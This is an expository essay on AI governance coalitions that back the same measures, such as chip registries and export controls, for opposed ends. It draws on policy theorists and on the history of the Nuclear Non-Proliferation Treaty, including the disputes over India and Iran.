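# Agreement on Means and Disagreement on Ends in AI Governance

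## What it means to share a measure and disagree about its purpose

AI governance covers the laws, treaties, company rules and technical controls that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Groups that want very different futures for the technology often ask governments for the same things: tests of the most capable AI systems, limits on who can buy the specialised chips that run them, and protection of the systems against theft. Some want their own country to build the most powerful AI first, while others want nobody to build it for a long time, or ever.

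One thesis about this overlap is that rival camps ask for the same measures but intend to use them for opposed ends, where an end is the outcome a group wants from a policy. On this view, the conflict returns when an official has to decide which chips to block or what to do about a system that failed its test. If the thesis is right, a long list of supporters is poor evidence of how anyone will use a measure. Theorists of law and politics were studying this kind of agreement decades before it arose in AI governance, and some of them approved of it.

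A shared measure is a policy instrument that groups with different ends all support. The alliance behind it is a dual-purpose coalition if its members back the measure for purposes that can conflict. A fracture is a split in that alliance that results from its members' different ends and appears when someone applies the measure.

### A chip registry with two uses

Companies train the most capable AI systems on many thousands of specialised processors at once. A chip registry lists these processors by identification number. Whoever makes, sells or resells a chip reports the transfer, so the registry's keeper knows who owns each chip and where it should be.

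*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares the available methods for checking the list. Inspectors can walk into a data centre and read serial numbers, which works well but is expensive. A cheaper method is to have a trusted server send the chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server. This method gives little information about chips that are still in a warehouse or on a ship.

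The registry could help verify a treaty. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train any AI system above a certain size. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how each could check on the other. The parties first locate the chips, then set aside sites that could not support a large training run. They may have to keep watching quite small sites, because a cheat could spread the work across many buildings. Each remaining data centre logs what its chips do, and verifiers confirm the logs, for instance by re-running part of the declared work. The data centre then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain to hide a violation. Scher and Thiergart think this last stage is difficult, but none of these checks can start without the registry.

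A government could use the same registry to enforce a blockade, which here means denying a rival country the chips it needs. It would do so through export controls, the rules that limit which goods firms may sell abroad and to whom. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls for goods with both civilian and military uses. The proposed Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering the bill in early December 2026 and that supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence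 bill.

Enforcing export controls and verifying an international agreement require nearly the same machinery until a chip is found to be missing. Avellar and Grunewald say that methods built to enforce American export controls would also be a trial run for monitoring future international agreements. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents a worldwide registry as a way to close gaps in "export controls or pause regimes", without favoring either. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls make a treaty easier to verify, because concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must take part. But they also say a treaty might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if export controls and very good security kept the American lead intact, since Washington could then regulate the most advanced AI alone. A registry could therefore be a step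 toward a treaty or part of a strategy that avoids the need for one.

A blockade of China and a treaty with it would require different lists of chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. The quoted requirement applies to chips that firms export or transfer "to or within a foreign country". That is enough for a blockade, but a treaty would also need the list to include chips inside the United States, and someone other than the American government would have to be able to read it.

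If talks on a training limit began once the registry was running, its supporters would split without any of them changing their minds. Those who wanted a treaty would ask Washington to open the records to foreign inspectors, and perhaps to allow sales to Chinese data centres that accept monitoring. Those who wanted a blockade would see both steps as giving away the advantage that the registry existed to protect.

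A stronger registry would make the choice harder to avoid. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains that the present bill would locate chips but could not disable them. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, plans a further proposal under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate. Whoever issues such licences can presumably withhold them. That power could be used to enforce a limit on every party to a treaty, or by one government to shut down another country's data centres.

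The two uses can sometimes be combined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that begins with a registry, adds audits and on-chip security features, and ends by restricting the most advanced chips for countries that don't join. Members would promise not to use their chips for excessively risky training. The agreement would serve as both a treaty among members and a blockade of other countries. This is coherent as long as everyone agrees which countries should be members, but it runs into trouble if some supporters want China in and others want it out.

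### Terms

During training, a computer program uses large amounts of data to adjust its model weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, until it performs well. The finished program is called a model. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model without having paid to train it.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. For a training run, it is measured as the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating point operations (FLOP). The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Rule-makers like this measure because they can apply it before anyone knows what a model can do, though it is only a rough stand-in for danger.

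A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary now. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, especially where it could cause serious harm. Evaluations can also serve opposed ends. If a test shows that a model is good at breaking into computer networks, one official has a reason to hold it back and another has a reason to want it for the armed forces.

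Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a system that could replace any employee who works remotely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, instead compares AI with human experts over a wide range of tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *AGI Global Risk* (2026) reports that lawmakers and experts who met in January 2026 broadly agreed the risks were serious but disputed the term. They traced those risks to the gradual growth of reasoning and autonomy rather than to one milestone. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people. Barnett and Scher say it would surpass humanity in every activity of strategic importance, including science, economic production and war.

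### Five camps

The race camp wants its own country to reach advanced AI first. Its greatest fear is that a rival will get there sooner and turn the lead into lasting dominance. Hausenloy (2025), an independent policy researcher, finds that some of the camp's American members would speed up the United States by removing regulation, while others care more about slowing China down.

The slowdown camp sees the race itself as the main danger. Its members want advanced AI built later and under agreed limits, and they fear that each side will cut corners because it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the problem as a game between two states. Under some conditions, both would rather pause together than race, but each fears pausing alone while the other keeps racing and wins.

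The halt camp fears human extinction and wants the development of superintelligence stopped until someone can show that it is safe. It includes Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect that a superintelligence built soon would not share human goals and would probably kill everyone, whichever country built it. They therefore consider an American victory about as bad as a Chinese one. They want governments to build an "off switch" now, meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects worldwide, and to use it later.

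Members of the deterrence camp expect states to hold each other back by threatening to disable rival AI projects. They most fear that one state will seek overwhelming superiority, and that war might follow. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the camp's best-known statement, proposes licensing sales of high-end chips so that officials know where each one is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing because it slows both sides, but warns that it could lead to military escalation.

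The diffusion camp wants AI spread widely and distrusts restrictions on access to it. It fears that heavy rules, meant to prevent dangers that may never arrive, will block AI's benefits or reserve them for a few. Many of its members doubt that AI development has a finish line. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual economic change of a familiar kind, while *AI 2027* predicts that superintelligence will be possible within a decade.

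These camps are simplifications, and other writers divide the field differently. A scheme published in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, has three camps: sprinters, marathoners and skeptics. Mazarr and Agachi's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025) sets out six model strategies. Many people also fit more than one camp. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recommends that Washington stop sprinting towards AGI and compete with China by spreading AI through the economy, which puts its author in the diffusion camp and arguably still in a race. There is also no sharp line between Hausenloy's hawks who would obstruct China and people who would give up an American superintelligence in exchange for a verified promise that China will not build one either.

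Public arguments do not always reveal a group's aims. In a leaflet supporting the Chip Security Act, the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety group, argues that the bill would keep American AI "dominant globally". The leaflet does not make clear whether the group wants dominance as well as safety or is choosing words that will persuade Congress.

There is some evidence that people's ends affect the advice they give once a crisis arrives. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants considered how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or speeding up American progress. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. The exercise is weak evidence about governments, but participants given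 the same facts made different recommendations depending on what they feared.

### When a dispute counts as a fracture

Coalitions quarrel all the time, so if every quarrel counted as support for the thesis, it would explain nothing. A case counts as a fracture only if the groups' purposes were incompatible, the dispute arose when someone applied the measure, and those purposes, not cost or incompetence, caused the dispute.

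Two purposes for a measure are incompatible when using it for one defeats the other. A senator who wants to use the registry to catch smugglers and a diplomat who wants to use it as practice for a treaty have different purposes, but both can be content for years. Their purposes become incompatible if, for example, the diplomat needs to show the records to Chinese inspectors and the senator wants China kept out of the system altogether.

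The thesis is that conflict returns after a measure has won, so ordinary bargaining over a bill does not count as an example. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act as untested and possibly unworkable. The association was outside the coalition, and nobody had yet applied the bill. Rehman supports tracking chips but complains that the bill is too weak, because "periodic" inspections would give owners time to move incriminating chips off-site beforehand and some deadlines fall later than the date by which Rehman expects advanced AI. Different expectations about AI explain part of that complaint, but it is still an argument about drafting.

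Poor execution is easily mistaken for a disagreement about ends. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau of Industry and Security as underfunded and dependent on outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for it for fiscal year 2027 would fully close the gap. They also recount a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors allege that smugglers set out dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A registry with these problems would not work for people who want a treaty or for people who want a blockade. The two sides may blame each other, but more inspectors and better checks would end the quarrel. If a dispute would persist even with extra money and competent officials, it probably comes from a disagreement about ends.

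This last condition is the hardest to apply because cost is a respectable objection, and a group that has lost faith in a measure's purpose may prefer to raise it. The best evidence is what each group said it wanted before the measure passed, and whether the later split followed those differences. Some cases will stay ambiguous, but others can count against the thesis. A coalition with incompatible purposes might apply its measure for decades without splitting, or might split over money alone.

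When agreement on a measure such as a registry breaks down, there are three possible results. Lawmakers may repeal the measure, and then both sides lose the registry. One side may take it over, possibly without a vote, since the officials who decide who may see the records can turn the registry into a tool for obstruction without any change to the statute. Or the measure may survive, with the registry still running and the two sides arguing over it again each time someone asks to open its records.

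## How scholars explained agreement without shared reasons, 1959–1995

A coalition can end in repeal, takeover or a lasting dispute, depending partly on what held it together. Between 1959 and 1995, scholars of administration, economics, philosophy and law gave different explanations of what holds coalitions together.

### Agreement as the test of a policy

Charles Lindblom, a political economist at Yale, thought that people with different ends should not try to settle them before choosing a policy. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an official making policy on inflation. Under what he called the root method, the official ranks every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings. He then lists every possible policy, including control of all prices and complete reliance on the market, and chooses the one that best serves the whole ranking.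 Under the branch method, he aims to keep prices level, considers one or two other goals and ignores the rest. Lindblom argued that officials use the branch method because nobody has the knowledge, or the agreed ranking of values, that the root method needs.

Lindblom's *Muddling Through* compares two ways of judging policy. Under the root method, a policy is good if it is the best means to a chosen end, which doesn't help people who want different ends. Under the branch method, the usual test is whether analysts agree on the policy, even if they disagree about its objective. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance, which liberals in Congress reportedly wanted to extend to strengthen federal welfare, and conservatives to reduce union demands for private pensions. Trying to convert either side to the other's reasons would have started a quarrel and gained nothing.

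This method leaves out important outcomes, alternatives and values. Lindblom accepted that because he thought officials remake policy continually, so a group neglected in one round can press its case in the next. This safeguard works when steps are small and reversible, but less well when a single action settles the matter, as it might if one government used chip licences to shut down a rival's data centres.

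Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky showed in *Implementation* (1973) that agreement on a policy does not ensure that it is carried out. They studied a jobs programme in Oakland, California, for which the federal Economic Development Administration promised about $23 million in 1966, mainly for public works such as an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal. The agency expected the projects to create some 3,000 jobs, chiefly for unemployed members of minority groups. The plan had wide support in Washington and in Oakland, but three years later the agency had spent only a fraction of the money and few of the jobs existed.

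Pressman and Wildavsky counted seventy clearances, or occasions on which the programme needed somebody's consent. If each clearance has a 99% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of obtaining all seventy is 0.99^70, or about 49%. The programme is then slightly more likely to fail than to succeed, even though each clearance is almost certain. If each has a 95% chance, the programme's chance falls to about 3%, and at 90% it is roughly one in 1,600.

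These figures are too pessimistic because they assume only one attempt at each clearance. A clearance with a 90% chance on each attempt has a 99% chance over two attempts, so allowing a second attempt at every step raises the programme's chance from one in 1,600 to 49%. If officials also bundled the seventy clearances into seven packages with a 99% chance each, the programme would have a 93% chance. Early approvals may also make later doubters more willing to agree. The arithmetic is therefore a better guide to delay than to defeat, and delay is largely what happened in Oakland.

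Many of the people who delayed the Oakland programme shared its goal. Some had other commitments or preferred other projects, and some disagreed about who was in charge. The delay was therefore mostly a failure of execution, not a split over the goal. Pressman and Wildavsky also distinguished failed implementation from a failure to get started. *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), which quotes them on this distinction, dates implementation from when legislators have passed a law and committed money to it, or a court has ruled.

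### Alliances of interest and alliances of conviction

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains this by comparison with laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the laws close their competitors for a day. Regulators are content too, since the laws are easy to administer.

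In a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle explains that the Baptists provide a public moral case that politicians can repeat to voters, while the bootleggers provide money and stay out of sight. He thought neither moral argument nor campaign contributions would be enough alone. The Baptists also watch whether the bars stay shut, so the bootleggers don't have to. But the bootleggers' support usually depends on the details of the rule. They would back a ban on Sunday sales and oppose a ban on Sunday drinking, because they want fewer competitors but just as many drinkers.

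Yandle saw the same pattern in the protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. Restrictions closed more than five million acres of federal timberland in the Pacific Northwest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to limit logging on 320,000 acres, but lumber prices rose sharply and its profit for the first quarter of 1992 was $86.6 million, up 81% from a year earlier. Both environmentalists and shareholders had reason to welcome the restrictions. Yandle's favorite example was the 1977 rule requiring new coal-fired power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from their smoke.

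Yandle considered such alliances durable because a rule that survives a hard political fight is worth at least what its supporters spent to win it, and anyone who wants to repeal it must face both groups voting together. He expected change to come mostly from outside. A new technology might make the protected business obsolete, as microwave and satellite links did to AT&T's telephone monopoly. Populations might move, costs might change unexpectedly, or voters might learn from new research what they were paying. Reorganised agencies and new congressional committees could matter as well. He did not list a quarrel between the Baptists and the bootleggers as a possible cause.

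Closing the bars gives both groups what they want, so applying the law does not force a choice between them. The alliance would be in trouble if the Baptists asked the sheriff to raid the bootleggers' stills. Yandle's theory therefore fits a coalition best when one rule can serve both purposes for years. The moral side of the bargain may also be less steady than he implied. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a review of the theory by an economist with experience of several administrations, finds that the moral arguments that win vary dramatically from one administration to another. An election could then make one partner much less useful to the other while both still wanted exactly what they had wanted before. (Critics of AI safety advocates have since borrowed Yandle's terms as an accusation.)

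The American political philosopher John Rawls wanted to know whether people would keep an agreement once they no longer needed it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how a free society could remain stable when its citizens would always disagree about religion and morality. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same constitutional principles, each for their own moral reasons. Legal Theory Lexicon's *Overlapping Consensus & Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (2004) gives the example of Catholics who affirm those principles based on the natural law tradition and secular humanists who affirm them for different reasons.

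Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, a truce that each party keeps because breaking it would do that party more harm than good for now. He compared such a truce to a treaty between two states with conflicting aims, each ready to pursue them at the other's expense if conditions changed. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century were in much the same position. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so they tolerated each other only while neither could prevail. The two kinds of agreement differ in what a group would do if it became dominant. Under an overlapping consensus, it would still keep the rules because its own morality supports them. Rawls thought a truce could become an overlapping consensus, since people who live under fair rules for long enough may come to value them.

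Yandle and Rawls both expected a bargain of interests, which Rawls called a modus vivendi, to last as long as the circumstances behind it. Yandle saw self-interest as making an alliance strong, while Rawls saw it as making one fragile, because they had different circumstances in mind. Bootleggers work in a fairly settled market, while the religious parties of the sixteenth century were competing for control of the state. Measures meant to change the balance of power, such as a chip blockade, strain a modus vivendi more than measures that leave the balance alone.

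### Agreement on outcomes and agreement on words

Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, defended agreement without shared reasons more fully than anyone before him. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how judges and others in legal disputes agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without settling the underlying principle. His lecture *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) uses the protection of endangered species as an example. People can support the same law because they think humans have duties to nature, because they value the stability of ecosystems, or because they hope obscure species will yield medicines.

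The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others proposed setting sentences by how well they deterred crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in punishment to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on choosing a theory of punishment and started from the average sentences judges had imposed in the past.

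Sunstein gives seven reasons for valuing such agreements. They let people who will never share a philosophy reach decisions and keep society stable. They also help those people live together and show each other respect, because nobody has to attack a neighbour's deepest beliefs to settle a case. A single theory of a subject as broad as free speech would probably be too crude for the many values involved. People who lose a case "lose a decision, but not the world", and may win the next one. Leaving questions open also allows moral views to change. Narrow reasoning is easier than a complete theory for busy people with limited abilities, and it fits a legal system that must treat thousands of earlier decisions as fixed.

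Sunstein also accepts that agreement does not make a rule just. Everyone may understand a law that forbids anyone under twenty to work, but it would still be a bad law. By basing its guidelines on past practice, the Sentencing Commission may have carried over past ignorance or prejudice. Some beliefs deserve a direct challenge, such as those that rest on plain errors of fact or deny basic human dignity. Most of his argument concerns judges, who have little time and no democratic mandate. Legislatures and social movements may argue openly from grand principles, and he credits such principles with a part in the Civil War and the New Deal. His defence therefore only partly supports extending the idea to an alliance of lobby groups, as Stix and Maas attempted in AI policy.

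Sunstein saw different risks in agreement on a particular outcome and agreement on an abstraction. People who all favour racial equality may disagree about affirmative action in a particular case. American legislators have often been able to create large regulatory agencies only by requiring that rules be "feasible" or "reasonable", or leave "a margin of safety", and then leaving others who had taken no part in the agreement to decide what those words meant. Sunstein granted that such wording can hide large disagreements about particular cases, but he still thought it useful. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein 2007) describes agreement on abstract phrases as crucial to making constitutions. Rawls was also interested in people who agree on abstractions but disagree on particulars, while Sunstein was mainly interested in people who agree on particulars but disagree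 on abstractions.

A specific measure can still leave the important outcome open. Sunstein discusses a law that set a thirty-year minimum sentence for using a firearm in connection with a drug sale. A man named Smith offered his gun as payment for cocaine. The Supreme Court held that he had used it, since the trade put a gun among criminals. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that Smith had not used it as a weapon. The legislators had agreed on the law's words without deciding Smith's case. Similarly, people who agree that a registry should list every advanced chip may not have agreed on who can read the list.

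*Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995), by the political scientist Richard Matland, sorts policies into four types by how ambiguous they are and how much conflict they cause. In his theory, a different factor decides the outcome for each type.

When a policy is clear and few people object, Matland calls its implementation administrative, and the outcome depends on resources, as in the campaign to eradicate smallpox. A central authority knows what to do, passes orders down and, with enough money and staff, gets similar results everywhere. When a policy is clear but people fight over it, he calls implementation political, and the outcome depends on power. Opponents of busing to desegregate schools understood what officials were asking of them, so the outcome depended on whether officials could compel them to comply or bargain them into it.

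Matland calls implementation experimental when a policy is unclear but causes little conflict. Head Start, the preschool programme for poor American children, began before anyone knew which methods would work. Results vary from place to place with local conditions, especially who takes part and what they know. In symbolic implementation, his last type, the policy is both unclear and contested, and the strongest coalition in each place decides the outcome. The community action agencies of the 1960s, for example, had a vague instruction to involve poor residents in fighting poverty, and local groups fought over what that meant.

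Matland also observed that clear goals tend to cause conflict, because opponents can see what they stand to lose. Lawmakers can therefore reduce conflict over a bill by making it vague. For a dual-purpose coalition, vague wording may only postpone the conflict and move it to the agencies that carry out the law.

### Whether the coalition lasts, and who wins

These theories predict different outcomes for the coalition behind the chip registry if a president opens talks with Beijing and asks to share the records.

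Lindblom's account suggests that the two sides would bargain again, perhaps over a trial at a handful of data centres, and that neither would win outright. By Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic, the use that needs fewer clearances is more likely to go ahead. Sharing the records would require the consent of foreign officials as well as American ones, so the treaty could lose out even if nobody in Washington opposed it.

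Yandle would expect the alliance to hold until something outside it changed, such as the price of chips or the technology for making them. In the meantime, the interests that shaped the details would gain most. A side that grows stronger will still keep to the agreement's rules if both sides accept them on moral grounds, but if the agreement is only a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense, that side will take the registry as soon as it can easily do so.

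On Sunstein's account, if the statute specified who could read the records, the two sides agreed on an outcome, and whoever dislikes that outcome has lost one decision. If it required only that access be "appropriate", an official or a judge will choose between the two sides. In Matland's model, whoever has the power to make others comply decides how a clear but contested statute is carried out. If the statute is vague and contested, the strongest coalition in each office that handles requests would decide, and different offices might decide differently.

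The theories also differ about when an agreement is likely to split. Yandle's and Rawls's theories suggest it will split after circumstances change, for example through a price shock or a shift in power. Sunstein's account of abstract agreements and Matland's account of vague policies suggest it will split when an official first has to decide what the words mean, even if nothing else has changed.

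## The Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1968: disarmament and peaceful nuclear use

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, is a model for some plans for governing AI. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. About 190 states belong to it. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and governments disagree about whether North Korea has legally left.

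The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others, which promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. In return for their promise, the other members expected help with nuclear power and, eventually, the disarmament of these five. Members have argued over both expectations for almost as long as the treaty has existed.

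### The bargain, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles, six of which contain the main bargain. Article I bars nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping non-nuclear states make them. Article II bars non-nuclear states from receiving them, making them or seeking help to make them. Neither article defines "manufacture", so the text does not settle how close a country can come to making a bomb before it violates the treaty.

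Article III requires the non-nuclear states to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect any diversion of nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty. Any member that exports nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear state must make sure that safeguards cover the material. The article also requires safeguards to avoid hampering members' economic development.

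Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "in conformity with Articles I and II". Members also promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The article does not mention uranium enrichment, the process at the centre of the dispute with Iran.

In a single sentence, Article VI commits every member "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. It sets no deadline and doesn't specify a number of warheads.

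Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It also called for a conference after 25 years, where a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. Members could meet every five years to review the treaty. Under Article VIII, no amendment can pass without the votes of all the nuclear-weapon states.

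### What each group wanted in 1968

The Soviet Union at first wanted mainly to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999), a history by Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who worked on the treaty, cites a foreign policy note of January 1967 that called for an agreement denying West Germany access to such weapons "in any form". American officials believed that Moscow's view broadened later, partly because of China's nuclear tests. They themselves feared that nuclear weapons would spread widely. In the mid-1960s, American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to acquire the bomb, according to *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified records from the National Security Archive.

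The United States also wanted to protect its arrangements with its allies. It kept nuclear weapons in West Germany, in American custody, for German forces to use if war broke out. American officials told the West German government that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, and they avoided flaunting the arrangement in front of Soviet diplomats. The Soviet foreign ministry decided that nuclear consultations within NATO need not block the treaty, since the text did not refer to them. Both sides knew they disagreed about these arrangements and left the issue out of the treaty.

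West Germany, Japan, Italy and Switzerland, industrial states without nuclear weapons, feared that inspectors would interfere with their reactors or steal trade secrets, while the nuclear powers' industries escaped inspection. Members of Euratom, the European nuclear agency, already inspected themselves and wanted to continue. Timerbaev traces the clause about economic development to the industrial states without nuclear weapons, along with a line in the preamble that favors checks at "certain strategic points". These governments also resisted giving up nuclear weapons permanently. The United States had wanted a treaty of unlimited duration, but Italy and West Germany asked for a time limit, and Washington agreed to 25 years.

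The non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, wanted the nuclear powers to give something up as well. In 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted the principle that the treaty should contain "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" (Shaker, 2016). Yet the draft that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Mexico was the first to propose a separate article on disarmament, which became Article VI. India's atomic energy chief asked for much more, including a freeze on the superpowers' arsenals.

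Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, suggested instead that non-nuclear states renounce the bomb unless the nuclear powers failed to make progress on disarmament and on protecting them from attack, so that each side's promise would depend on the other's. Adrian Fisher, one of the American negotiators, suspected that the Italian government wanted to drop the idea, and the treaty went ahead without it. In Article VI, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate, which the other states could read as a promise to disarm. The journalist Fred Kaplan later called it "amazing" that anyone had taken such loose wording seriously.

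### India's test and the suppliers' response

India refused to sign the treaty. Canada, which was helping India build a civilian nuclear industry, warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that India could lose that help if it refused. According to National Security Archive documents, she replied that India had to keep the option of making nuclear weapons because China and Pakistan were nearby.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and described it as a peaceful explosive. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be separated from the used fuel and used in new fuel or a bomb. The description was less absurd then than it seems now, because some American officials had still hoped in the 1960s to use nuclear explosions in civil construction, and Article V of the treaty promises members a share in any benefits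 from such explosions.

India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. But the test drew attention to a gap in Article III, which required safeguards on exported material but did not require the buyer to accept them on its other nuclear activities. A country could import an inspected reactor while running an uninspected one. The treaty also did not list the equipment it covered. Timerbaev explains that agreeing on a list would have greatly delayed the article and perhaps the whole treaty, so exporting states drew up a "trigger list" in the early 1970s.

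A wider group of exporters, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, met in London from 1975 to 1977. They discussed selling only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear activities. The United States adopted that rule in 1978, but the group did not agree on it until 1992–93.

Suppliers saw these controls as a way of carrying out the treaty, but many developing countries thought a small group of exporters was restricting the exchange that Article IV had promised them. According to Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995*, non-aligned members also objected at the second review conference, in 1980, that suppliers were cooperating with countries outside the treaty.

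The suppliers made that complaint harder to answer in September 2008. At Washington's urging, they exempted India from the full-scope rule, although India had tested more weapons in 1998 and still refused to join the NPT. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. Supporters argued correctly that inspectors would see more of India's industry. But India gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its bombs, and NPT members had given up the bomb partly to get that trade. Washington wanted a strategic partner in Asia and accepted the damage to the rule.

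### Iran's claim to enrich uranium

Unlike India, Iran is a party to the treaty, and has been since 1970, so the dispute over its uranium enrichment tests the treaty's wording. Only about 0.7% of the atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share by removing other uranium atoms. Most power reactors need fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%.

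A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235, the isotope used in both reactor fuel and weapons. To raise its share to 4%, an enrichment plant must remove about 825 of the other atoms. To raise it to 90%, which is weapons grade, the plant must remove only about 167 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, so the true proportions differ, but most of the work is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station. The same kind of machine can enrich uranium to either level. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but they cannot measure its owner's future intentions.

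American officials saw this problem before the treaty opened for signature. A State Department analyst warned in 1968 that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, announce its withdrawal, and quickly build a weapon. North Korea took a similar route, though it broke safeguards rules. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

In 2002 an opposition group exposed an enrichment plant that Iran had hidden. In a 2015 agreement, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and accepted closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched to 60%. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites soon afterwards. A wider war followed in 2026. According to JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium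 stockpile*, the war's opening strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Iran's stock of 60% uranium is 400 kilograms. By the same simplified count of atoms, uranium at 60% is more than 99% of the way to weapons grade.

The treaty's text gives Iran a reasonable argument that it may enrich uranium. Article IV covers "all the Parties", and Article III sets conditions for the peaceful export of equipment that produces fissile material to states without nuclear weapons, which suggests that these states may own it. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium without having weapons of their own. In October 2026 Iran's envoy told the UN that no state could rewrite the treaty to take this right away, according to Press TV's *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026). Press TV's *Russia dismisses US call for Iran to abandon ‘inalienable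 right’* (2026) reported that Russia's envoy to the IAEA also called the right inalienable. Press TV is an Iranian state outlet, so its reports are good evidence of Iran's position but not of its conduct.

Washington has argued that Article IV protects only nuclear activity that conforms with Article II. On this view, a country that hid an enrichment plant and then enriched uranium far beyond what a power reactor needs has weakened its claim to a peaceful purpose. Washington has also pointed out that Article IV never mentions enrichment.

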